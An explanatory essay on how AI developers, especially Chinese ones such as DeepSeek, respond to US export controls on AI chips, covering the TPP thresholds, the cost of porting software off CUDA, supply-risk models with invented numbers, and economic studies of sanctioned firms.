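# How AI developers respond to restrictions on compute and markets: diversifying or absorbing the constraint

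## The restrictions and the two ways to respond

Companies that build large artificial-intelligence models depend on a small number of suppliers for specialised processors, memory, networking equipment, software and data centres, and on customers to pay for them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful processors to China, and it has tightened, suspended and rewritten those restrictions several times. Other developers have lost supplies or markets through sanctions, shortages, a rival that closed its service to them, or a dispute with their own government. Some developers have responded by adding suppliers, locations or products. Others have kept their existing platform, method or policy and accepted the consequences.

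Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic these models require. The American company Nvidia makes the best-known ones, its graphics processing units (GPUs), and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese counterpart. Training builds a model and can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference runs the finished model for users, and a chip that performs poorly in training may be adequate for inference.

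### Where a developer can lose its supplies

Chips are the tightest bottleneck, because Nvidia dominates their design and very few factories, chiefly TSMC's in Taiwan, can make them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the American export rules. These include "foreign direct product" rules, which cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS can require a licence for a type of chip, a destination or a use. It can also put an organisation on its Entity List, after which nobody may send that organisation US-controlled goods without a licence.

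A supplier can also decide to stop shipments itself. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company no longer shipped its licensed data-centre chips to China. According to The Indian Express, she did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

A developer that cannot buy chips can design its own, but it then needs a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. An article in the National Law Review (2026) lists using a foundry as one of three ways Chinese companies shut out of the market for advanced chips could still get advanced computing power. The other two were renting time on chips in someone else's data centre and having chips diverted through a third country. US rules now affect all three.

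AI chips also depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. A fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. HBM came under the controls in December 2024. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, judged that including HBM would close potential loopholes. The measure hurts Chinese chipmakers at least as much as Chinese buyers of Nvidia products, because domestic AI chips need the same kind of memory.

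Networking matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange partial results many times a second, and slow links leave expensive processors idle. American rules cover some of the equipment that pools the performance of several computers, and the first AI chip controls used the speed of a chip's external links as one criterion for restricting it.

A developer can rent a data centre as easily as build one. For years, the main gap in the American restrictions was remote access, meaning the use of someone else's chips over a network. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close that gap with a rule that requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of compute. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the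 rule's purpose as preventing circumvention through data centres in third countries.

Restrictions on software and customers are easier to overlook. A developer may rely on a vendor's programming tools, or on another company's model for coding help or training data, and the owner can withdraw access to either. A state can also control models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, for example, would have added the weights of certain advanced models (the numbers that training produces) to the list of controlled goods. A developer can lose customers when sanctions close a country's market, or when a government dislikes its terms and buys from another company.

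### How the rules measure a chip

The US rules rest mainly on a quantity called total processing performance, or TPP. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions a second. A multiply-accumulate takes three numbers A, B and C and computes A × B + C, which is most of what a neural network does. The factor of 2 follows the industry's habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers, and it enters the formula because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long. Multiplying speed by length puts the different modes on one scale.

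Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832, which matches the figure in the National Law Review. The October 2023 rule requires a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's.

The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could get the same computing power from more small chips, each below the threshold. A chip now falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lower category, with lighter conditions, covers data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and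 a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia designed a series of weaker chips to stay within these limits. The October 2022 rule restricted only chips that exceeded both a computing threshold and a limit on the speed of their links to other chips. So Nvidia slowed the links on its two leading products, the A100 and the H100, kept their arithmetic speed essentially unchanged, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and the H800. BIS concluded within a year that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The 2023 rule removed the link-speed test, which brought both chips under control.

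Nvidia's next design was the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 are just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. By TPP, it has about 15 per cent of the H100's power. But TPP does not count memory, and the H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, so the percentage greatly understates how well it runs trained models.

The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China fills part of that gap. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and better memory. In its Federal Register notice (2026), BIS moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Nvidia's next generation is still too powerful to qualify, with a TPP of 36,000 for the B200. To qualify, exporters must also certify that a sale will not delay any US customer's order, and shipments of a product to China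 may not exceed half of what US customers have received.

The steps between these rules were less orderly. The AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing to the whole world, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS abandoned it four months later amid protests from industry and allied governments. The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for another year and a half. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* links that period to the growth of data centres in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy. Policy on the H20 and H200 chips also went through reversals. According to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the Trump administration approved H200 sales in principle in December 2025, then asked for comments on the proposed conditions,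 and Nvidia passed on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance.

| Date | US step | Effect on Chinese access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips | A100 and H100 need a licence; Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 instead | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 (in force 17 November) | TPP and density thresholds; controls reach more countries and the overseas arms of Chinese companies | A800 and H800 need a licence; Nvidia develops the H20 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
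| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing | Never enforced | Morrison Foerster |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | H20 sales stop | Nvidia's announcements |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Renting abroad continues to grow | Reuters |
| July–August 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | H20 sales become possible again | Nvidia's announcements |
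| December 2025 | President Trump approves H200 sales in principle | No immediate deliveries | Khaleej Times |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing for H200-class chips | Licences follow from the spring | Federal Register |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule in force; BIS formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule | Large-scale renting abroad needs a licence | Morrison Foerster |

Changes to the US controls were as much of a practical difficulty for Chinese developers as the strictness of the controls. A company that planned its 2025 purchases around the H20 lost access to the chip in April and could hope to buy it again in July. Beijing also limited Nvidia imports, so developers faced possible policy changes from two governments.

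### Why changing chips is expensive

An AI developer with an unreliable chip supplier would naturally look for another. The obstacle to switching is mostly software, particularly CUDA, the programming platform that Nvidia introduced in the mid-2000s and has extended ever since.

Researchers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, but every operation in it calls a kernel, a small routine written for a specific processor. On Nvidia hardware, those kernels come from CUDA's libraries or from the developer's own engineers, who write custom ones in CUDA when they need more speed. Another Nvidia library moves data between chips. Porting the model to a chip such as Huawei's Ascend, which has its own platform, CANN, means rewriting and retuning all of this until the model works as well as it did before.

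Engineers porting a model generally begin by finding operations whose kernels are missing or slow on the new platform and writing new ones. They then adjust how the model divides its work, because the new chip has a different amount of memory and different links to neighbouring chips. Next they run a model whose behaviour they know and compare results, since small differences in rounding can build up over weeks of training and spoil a run. Finally, they make the system reliable at scale, because a cluster of several thousand chips has frequent hardware faults and the software must recover from each without losing days of work. Inference is easier at every step, because the weights no longer change and a failed request loses only seconds of work. Developers therefore tend to port inference first and may never port training.

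Developers must do most of this work before the new chips are useful, and must repeat part of it whenever they change the model's design. This also explains why the A800, H800 and H20 appeal to them. A weaker Nvidia chip runs the code a developer already has, while a domestic chip with a higher TPP may sit idle for months until the code is ready.

There is little direct evidence of how developers weigh this choice. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, told NPR that Chinese developers still say they prefer Nvidia chips (Pak, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*), though this is one analyst's summary of private conversations. Triolo also says that Chinese chipmakers have not been able to meet demand.

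### Diversification and absorption

Diversification means adding a supplier, location, model source or market so that no single restriction can stop the developer's work. Absorption means keeping the existing platform, method or policy and accepting the resulting higher costs, efficiency work, slower releases or lost revenue. A developer's core practice is whatever it tries to keep unchanged, which may be a hardware platform, a way of training or a set of rules about who may use the product. These are working definitions, since neither diversification nor absorption has a settled meaning in writing on export controls. Absorption here is unrelated to "absorptive capacity", the management scholars' term for a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge and use it.

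Under the first definition, a developer with two chip suppliers has diversified only if it could continue with just one of them. If both suppliers depend on the same foundry or the same government's permission, the second adds capacity but little security of supply.

Three other responses resemble these two but are distinct from them. One is forced replacement, in which a company moves to another supplier because it has lost all access to the old one. A company on the Entity List that switches from Nvidia to Huawei may still have only one supplier, and it did not choose when to switch.

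A developer that relocates uses the same supplier's chips in a different place. In August 2026 Nvidia delivered the first H200s to ByteDance and Tencent in mainland China, but each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. Chips in a foreign data centre still run CUDA and still need the US government's permission. A new location counts as diversification when it protects against a risk such as a power shortage or an import ban at home, and the developer could fall back on the old site if the new one closed.

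Evasion is obtaining controlled goods or services in breach of the rules, such as by shipping chips to China through a company in a third country. The line between evasion and relocation has moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything to the user. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered much of the renting of computing capacity by Chinese firms, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. A contract that a developer signed as a lawful relocation may therefore look like a violation in retrospect.

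### Evidence for each response

Four kinds of evidence help to tell the responses apart, and each can mislead.

The mix of chips a developer buys is the most direct evidence of its response. A rising share from a second vendor suggests diversification, while continued buying of weaker or more expensive chips from the first suggests absorption. According to Triolo, some Chinese firms combine older Nvidia chips with domestic ones, which is a little of each. Export approvals are weaker evidence, because companies may not buy all the chips they are licensed to buy, and the chips they do buy may not yet be working. Approvals were a very misleading measure of Chinese compute for most of 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says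 Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had arrived. Nvidia then recorded $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and three weeks later said that it had stopped shipping.

Ported software is harder to fake. A developer that publishes code or model files that run on Ascend chips has done at least some of the work of supporting a second platform. Such a release usually proves only that the chips can be used for inference, not that they trained the model. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the parameters themselves may give evidence of the training hardware. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggestive of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Such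 patterns could not show whether the chips were in a rented data center in Malaysia or had been smuggled into China.

A developer that absorbs a compute shortage may take longer between models, release smaller ones or limit how much customers can use them. A long gap between releases is weak evidence of absorption on its own, because releases slip for many reasons, including safety testing and failed training runs. It is informative mainly when the company itself blames a shortage.

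Stated policy is the best guide to what a developer regards as its core practice, because only the developer can say what it refuses to change. But it is also the easiest evidence to produce. A promise to move to domestic chips pleases Beijing whether or not any training moves, and a refusal to alter a usage policy is most convincing when the developer has already lost a customer over it.

A company can respond in both ways at once. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has diversified its hardware by training and running them on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. When the Pentagon pressed it in early 2026 to drop limits on military uses of Claude, Anthropic kept the limits and absorbed the loss of government business.

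## When adding a supplier is worth the cost

A second chip supplier costs a developer money every year and helps mainly in the years when the first one fails. Manufacturers face the same problem with parts and raw materials, and operations researchers have built models of it that also apply to compute, with some changes.

### Stock, a second source, rerouting or acceptance

Tomlin (2006), in *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies*, studied a firm that sells one product and can buy it from two suppliers. One is cheap but sometimes stops delivering, while the other always delivers but charges more. The firm can hold stock or always buy from the reliable supplier. It can also buy from the cheap supplier and switch only when a disruption starts, which Tomlin calls contingent rerouting. Or it can do nothing and lose sales, which he calls passive acceptance.

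Tomlin solved a simple case in which the firm cares only about its average profit, the cheap supplier has unlimited capacity while it is working, and the reliable one cannot raise its output at short notice. That last condition rules out rerouting. He proved that the firm should then use only one of the remaining three responses. The choice depends heavily on the cheap supplier's uptime, the share of time it can deliver, and on whether disruptions are frequent and short or rare and long. At the same uptime, buying from the reliable supplier becomes more attractive relative to holding stock as disruptions become rarer and longer.

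An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the cheap supplier can deliver 80 per cent of the time, the reliable one charges 10 per cent more, and holding stock costs 1 per cent of its value a month. If the cheap supplier fails for one month in every five, the firm needs one month's stock, which costs about 0.9 per cent of monthly purchases to hold. If it instead fails for two years in every ten, its uptime is the same, but the firm needs 24 months' stock and must hold it for eight years before using any. The holding cost rises to about 22 per cent of monthly purchases, more than double the reliable supplier's premium. The premium is 10 per cent in both cases because it depends on how much the firm buys, not on when the failures happen. Accepting the failures also costs the same in both cases, a fifth of the firm's profit if customers do not wait. It is therefore cheaper than using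 the reliable supplier whenever the profit on a unit is less than half of what the firm pays for it.

American chip controls have caused both short and long interruptions in supply. A company with a few months of spare chips could have covered the halt in H20 sales in 2025. The restriction on the H100 has lasted four years, and hardly any company can stockpile enough chips for that long.

Chips also differ from the goods in Tomlin's model because a developer that buys them before a ban can run them for years afterwards, whereas a manufacturer uses up its stock of parts. Those chips soften the restriction, but they fall behind as competitors install newer ones and do not let the developer grow. Rerouting is also harder for a developer than for most manufacturers. Tomlin found that it is often part of the best plan, and can cut costs significantly, when the reliable supplier can increase its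 output. But a developer whose code runs only on CUDA cannot switch to Huawei chips on the day of a ban, and once it has ported the code, it has already paid much of the cost of a second source.

### A worked example

This example also uses invented numbers, only to show how the parts of the decision fit together. A developer with one chip platform gets 100 units of compute in an unrestricted year. In a restricted year it gets 40, from its older chips and whatever weaker ones its supplier may still sell. A developer with two platforms gets 95 units in an unrestricted year, because it splits its engineers and its orders, and 80 in a restricted one. Porting to the second platform takes a one-time 30 units.

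The second platform therefore costs 5 units in an unrestricted year and adds 40 in a restricted one. If a share p of years is restricted, the average gain per year is

40p − 5(1 − p) = 45p − 5,

and two platforms win over T years when

T(45p − 5) > 30.

If a third of years are restricted, a second platform adds an average of 10 units a year, and the developer recovers the porting cost after three years. If 80% of years are restricted, it adds 31 units a year, and the developer recovers the cost after about one. If at most one year in nine is restricted, the developer never recovers the cost, because the 5 units lost in each ordinary year add up to at least as much as the platform gains in restricted years.

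The planning horizon matters nearly as much as the risk. A start-up with enough money for two years should port only if it expects more than 44 per cent of years to be restricted. For a large company that plans ten years ahead, the threshold is 18 per cent. Two developers with the same view of American policy can therefore make opposite choices.

The formula treats every unit of compute as equally valuable, which is probably wrong for a developer short of compute, since 40 units may be too few to train a competitive model. With p at 0.1, the second platform loses half a unit a year on average, plus 3 more if the developer spreads the porting cost over ten years. Many companies would give up 3.5 units a year to raise their worst year from 40 to 80, much as households buy fire insurance that loses money on average. Tomlin similarly found that a risk-averse firm can do best by holding some stock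 and buying part of its supply from the reliable source.

### When the second supplier cannot deliver enough

The example assumes that the second supplier can provide 40 extra units in a restricted year. If it can provide at most c, the average gain becomes p(c + 5) − 5 units a year, so a low cap can reverse the decision.

| Most the second supplier can deliver in a restricted year (invented) | Total compute in a restricted year | Share of years that must be restricted before the second platform covers its running cost | Years to recover the porting cost if p = 1/3 | Years to recover it if p = 0.8 |
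|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 80 | 11% | 3 | about 1 |
| 20 units | 60 | 20% | 9 | 2 |
| 10 units | 50 | 33% | never | about 4 |

If the new supplier can deliver at most 20 units and restrictions apply in a third of years, the developer needs nine years to recover the porting cost, which is probably longer than the chips would stay useful. If the supplier can deliver only 10 units, the developer never recovers the cost at that rate of restriction, but the supplier is worth adding if restrictions are nearly permanent.

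The cap on what a second supplier can deliver is likely to be lowest when a developer most needs the supply. Controls on Nvidia chips affect every Chinese developer at once, and all of them turn to the same few domestic chipmakers. Tomlin's model leaves out this competition because it has a single buyer. American controls on memory and chipmaking equipment also limit what the domestic chipmakers can produce, so American controls are partly responsible for both the loss of the first supplier and the shortage at the second. A developer may therefore have reason to sign a supply contract well before it needs the chips.

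### The value of waiting

So far we have assumed that the developer knows p, the share of years that will be restricted. In practice it has to guess, and the guess may improve with time. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued that a firm in this situation should not make an irreversible investment merely because the expected return exceeds the cost. A firm that invests today gives up the option of deciding later, when it knows more, so the return must also cover the value of that option. Porting is this kind of investment, because a company can rarely resell the software it has tuned for a particular chip.

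Suppose the invented developer plans five years ahead. No restriction applies in the first year, and at the end of that year the government will either restrict chips for the other four years or drop the idea for good, with equal odds. If the developer ports now, it pays 30 units for porting and 5 for running two platforms in the first year. If the restriction comes, it gains 40 units in each of the next four years. Otherwise it drops the second platform and gains nothing. The average result is 80 − 35 = 45 units, which is better than never porting. If the developer instead waits a year and ports only if the restriction comes, the average result is (160 − 30) / 2 = 65 units, 20 more than if it ports now.

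The benefit of waiting depends on porting quickly. If porting takes a year, the developer that waited has 40 units instead of 80 in the first restricted year. It loses 20 units on average, which cancels the benefit. If porting takes longer than a year, waiting is the worse choice. Because inference is easier to port than training, a developer can wait longer before porting it.

Waiting also helps only if the uncertainty ends. A Chinese developer that decided in April 2025 to wait until American chip policy settled would still have been waiting in November 2026. Such a developer may do best to port a small part of its work, such as inference for one product, which costs much less than moving everything and shortens the delay if the developer later has to port the rest.

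### What firms did when American suppliers withdrew

Economists have measured few of these quantities for AI developers, but several groups have studied what happened to large numbers of Chinese firms when the United States restricted their suppliers. Most use difference-in-differences, meaning they compare how affected firms changed after a restriction with how similar, unaffected firms changed over the same years, and attribute the difference to the restriction.

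In *Securing Technological Leadership*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) matched Chinese firms on the Entity List and two smaller Commerce Department lists to a commercial database of supplier relationships. They could link 92 listed Chinese organisations to American suppliers, and they followed firms from three years before a listing to three years after. Their estimates imply that, compared with similar firms, listed firms ended about 70 to 75 per cent more relationships with American suppliers and formed roughly 50 to 60 per cent more with Chinese suppliers. The total number of suppliers barely changed, but the Chinese share rose by about a third and the American share fell by about a quarter.

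Listed firms also appear to have bought more from other countries. Suppliers in countries allied with the United States had 14 to 17 per cent higher revenue after one of their Chinese customers was listed. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of the Dutch company ASML, which sold chipmaking machines to Chinese firms for years before the Dutch government restricted the trade.

These results suggest that companies under restriction can quickly find another supplier, but they are much weaker evidence that the replacement is any good. The database records that a relationship exists, so a new domestic supplier counts as much as the lost American one even if its product is half as good. The evidence on the Chinese side also rests on just 211 yearly observations of listed firms, compared with more than 271,000 of unlisted ones.

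Crosignani and colleagues found that the effects spread to firms that were not on any list. After one of its Chinese customers was listed, an American supplier ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with its other Chinese customers than comparable suppliers did. It also formed fewer new ones. The paper reports a fall of 60 to 68 per cent, but its published coefficients imply about 40. Suppliers may have feared that an unlisted buyer would pass goods on to a listed one, or would be listed next. A Chinese developer that has never been on the Entity List is therefore more likely to lose an American supplier than the rules alone would suggest.

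This hurt the suppliers too. In the 20 trading days after an announcement, their share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million in market value per company. Over the next three years they did not replace the lost Chinese customers with new ones at home or in allied countries. That gives a supplier a strong reason to keep designing products that it is still allowed to sell in China, as Nvidia did.

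Total trade may have changed less than individual relationships. Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, found no evidence that export controls reduced American exports to China between 2017 and 2021, relative to exports to other countries. Licensed sales and sales to other Chinese buyers can make up for lost sales to listed firms, so a broken relationship does not necessarily mean an equal loss of goods.

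Losing access to American suppliers seriously damaged firms' finances, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. The researchers began with 1,227 Chinese entries on the Entity List and found enough financial data for 149 firms, both public and private. Over the five years after listing, these firms' revenue fell by 58 per cent on average relative to similar unlisted firms, employment by 33 per cent and cash by 51 per cent. Listing had no significant effect on their solvency.

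The solvency result is weaker than it looks, because the sample included only firms that reported accounts for at least three years after their listing and so left out firms that failed quickly. The revenue figure may instead overstate the losses, because Albertson and colleagues could not see whether listed firms had moved business to newly created sister companies.

The MITRE researchers also found that listed firms ran down their cash but cut staff more slowly than their sales fell, and seem to have kept much of their plant and equipment. The researchers conclude that firms spend their most liquid assets first and put off costly structural changes for as long as possible. The option argument predicts this behavior for a firm that hopes the restriction will end, but a firm with no good alternative would behave the same way, and the two are indistinguishable in the accounts.

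### Do restrictions induce innovation?

A developer that absorbs a restriction may become more capable if the shortage leads it to find better methods. Critics of export controls often make this argument about China as a whole, and defenders reply that Chinese firms remain years behind. Economists have tested the claim mostly with data on research spending and patents.

The strongest evidence for induced innovation comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The Commerce Department proposed controls on 77 categories of physical products but dropped 18 after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from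 the United States fell by 89.5 per cent. Their total imports of those goods fell by 55.4 per cent, so other countries did not fully replace the American supply. Their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent.

The affected firms increased their patenting broadly rather than concentrating on copying what they had lost. Patents related to the controlled products rose by 65.1 per cent, and patents on other subjects rose by 41.6 per cent. Domestic suppliers of the controlled goods concentrated more on those goods, and their related patent applications rose by 361 per cent. That rise was from a tiny base and comes to about 0.07 applications per firm.

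Patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also rose after 2007, which makes simple copying of foreign inventions a less likely explanation for these results. But the Commerce Department considered military value and whether other countries sold a product when it chose the 18 excluded products, so the firms that imported them may have differed in other ways. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in research spending did not. Several of the patent results also lost significance under another method, which needed complete records for every firm. The supplier network comes from tax invoices of 2014, seven years after the rule, so some of the firms in it may have entered the business because of the rule.

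The case against adding a supplier rests partly on how firms perform when they innovate with less foreign technology. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) summarises the authors' 2024 study in *Management Science*, which measured how often Chinese and American patents cite each other compared with patents from their own country. Equal rates in both directions mean full integration, and no cross-citation means full decoupling. Using the accounts of publicly listed companies, the study found that Chinese firms in more decoupled fields filed more patents but had lower profits, productivity and market value, which Han and colleagues describe as "reinventing the wheel". *How Does “Decoupling” Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, a summary of an earlier draft by Stanford University's China centre, SCCEI, reports that patenting rose in the short term, while productivity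 and value fell two to three years later.

The evidence conflicts most clearly on firms that the United States targets directly. Han and colleagues found that sanctioned Chinese firms, and the firms that depend on their technology, became less profitable and produced less innovation. But Albertson and colleagues cite four papers from 2024 and 2025 that found more patents and more research spending among Entity List firms. The 2007 study does not settle this, because its firms lost certain goods and could still buy everything else from American companies, whereas an Entity List firm faces a licence requirement for nearly all US-controlled goods. A firm that loses one input can spend its profits on finding a substitute, but a firm whose revenue has fallen by half may have no profits to spend. Patent counts are also hard to interpret, because a company can file many patents while recreating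 technology it used to buy.

Researchers agree more about how restrictions affect the suppliers of restricted firms. Liu and colleagues found a burst of related patents among domestic makers of controlled goods, and Han and colleagues found that firms upstream of sanctioned sectors became more productive and did more original research. This is the most useful result in the dispute for an AI developer, because if restrictions lead domestic chipmakers to improve, the cap on the second supplier's output rises over time. Porting software to that supplier's chips may then be worth the cost in three years even if it isn't this year. Until then, the developer may gain little from the innovation.

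### Private AI laboratories

None of these studies covers the companies at the centre of the argument about AI. The usual example is DeepSeek, a private Chinese laboratory known for training strong models with relatively little compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents its V3 and R1 models, which were trained on Nvidia's weakened H800 chips, as evidence of a capacity to innovate under constraint. The example is consistent with induced innovation, but nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited H100s. A laboratory with plenty of chips also benefits from training efficiently, since it can use the compute it saves to train a larger model.

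The samples exclude most such laboratories. Han and colleagues used companies listed on stock exchanges, and Liu and colleagues used large manufacturers. The MITRE data include private firms, but only those with several years of accounts. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both private Chinese laboratories, were founded in 2023. Developers that publish accounts, such as Tencent and Alibaba, earn most of their money from other businesses, so a shortage of chips for training may hardly show in their revenue.

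The data also cover little of the period since the first AI chip controls, in October 2022. The data on the 2007 rule end in 2013, the patent-citation data in 2021, and the supplier-relationship data in the third quarter of 2023. Only the MITRE accounts extend to 2024, and they measure the effect of being on the Entity List, which is a different restriction from losing access to a type of chip.

Even with newer data, the usual method of comparing restricted firms with unrestricted ones is hard to apply to the chip thresholds. It works for the Entity List, where researchers can compare listed firms with unlisted ones, but the thresholds apply to every company in China at once, so there is no unaffected Chinese developer to compare with. Economists could compare developers that relied heavily on Nvidia with those that relied on it less, but private companies rarely publish their mix of chips,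 and the heavy users may have been better developers to begin with.

Patents are also a poor record of what an AI laboratory learns, because much of the progress in training methods appears in technical reports and published code, and some of it never leaves the company. Secrecy also affects the hardware data. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), export controls may have led Chinese owners to disclose less about their machines, especially if they used smuggled chips, although the number of Chinese systems in its database rose again in 2024. Even a complete count of machines would not show which laboratories use them or how much of the work is training.

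## DeepSeek: from fewer Nvidia chips to Huawei chips

Liang Wenfeng, founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou. The lab publishes the weights of its models and unusually detailed accounts of how it trains them, so outsiders know a good deal about its methods, though much less about its chips.

DeepSeek first absorbed the American controls by staying on Nvidia hardware and getting more work out of it. Since 2025 it has also moved work to Huawei's Ascend chips. The evidence for this move is strong for inference, thinner for post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and weak for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens (fragments of text).

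### The chips DeepSeek already had

A 2024 paper by DeepSeek engineers describes Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s that the fund High-Flyer began building in 2021, a year before exporting the A100 required a licence. The controls stopped further purchases, but the company could keep using the chips it had. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, its first well-known reasoning model, DeepSeek acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them in preparatory work.

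Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many chips it has. The company has only described the machines it used for particular runs, so its published chip counts are a minimum. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800, H200 and H20.

Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been.

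### What the V3 training run cost

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue et al., 2024) describes a training run on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million is equivalent to about 57 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

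They also stated that this sum excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and because it is based on a rental price, it does not reflect what the company paid for its chips. Later accounts often did not mention these exclusions. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, simply gives the cost as approximately $5.5 million. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million for V3 with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, although OpenAI has never published a comparable figure.

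The excluded costs were probably much larger than the included ones. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a large model. If that held for V3, the compute for its development would have cost at least $28 million at the same rental price.

The GPU-hours themselves are plausible. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token, so its pre-training took about

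6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, this comes to about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's peak speed on 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its peak on 8-bit numbers. A competent team can achieve that, so 2,048 chips could certainly have done the run in the time stated. The sensible dispute over V3 is about what the $5.576 million figure leaves out.

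### How V3 saves arithmetic, memory and bandwidth

V3's efficiency comes mainly from four methods that each save something different. Only some of them help with the H800's slow links between chips. Nvidia had cut the speed of these links within a machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

Mixture-of-experts reduces the arithmetic a model needs. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In most layers of V3, the router picks eight of 256 experts, and every token also uses one shared expert. Each token therefore uses only 5.5 per cent of the parameters, and the training run needed about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size. But all 671 billion parameters still have to sit in memory, spread over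 many chips, and the system must send each token to whichever chips hold its experts. This adds traffic between chips, which the H800 handles badly.

Multi-head latent attention saves memory. As a language model reads a text, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. In a long conversation, this cache can fill a chip's memory. V3 compresses the keys and values into a short vector, stores that, and expands it when needed. It keeps 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, at two bytes each, or about 70 kilobytes per token. A 100,000-token conversation thus takes about 7 of the H800's 80 gigabytes of memory. Without compression, the same attention design would need about 400 gigabytes. Many rivals already used a design that needed less memory than that, so V3's advantage over them was several-fold. Expanding the vectors takes some extra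 arithmetic. The method helps mostly in inference and does not address slow links between chips.

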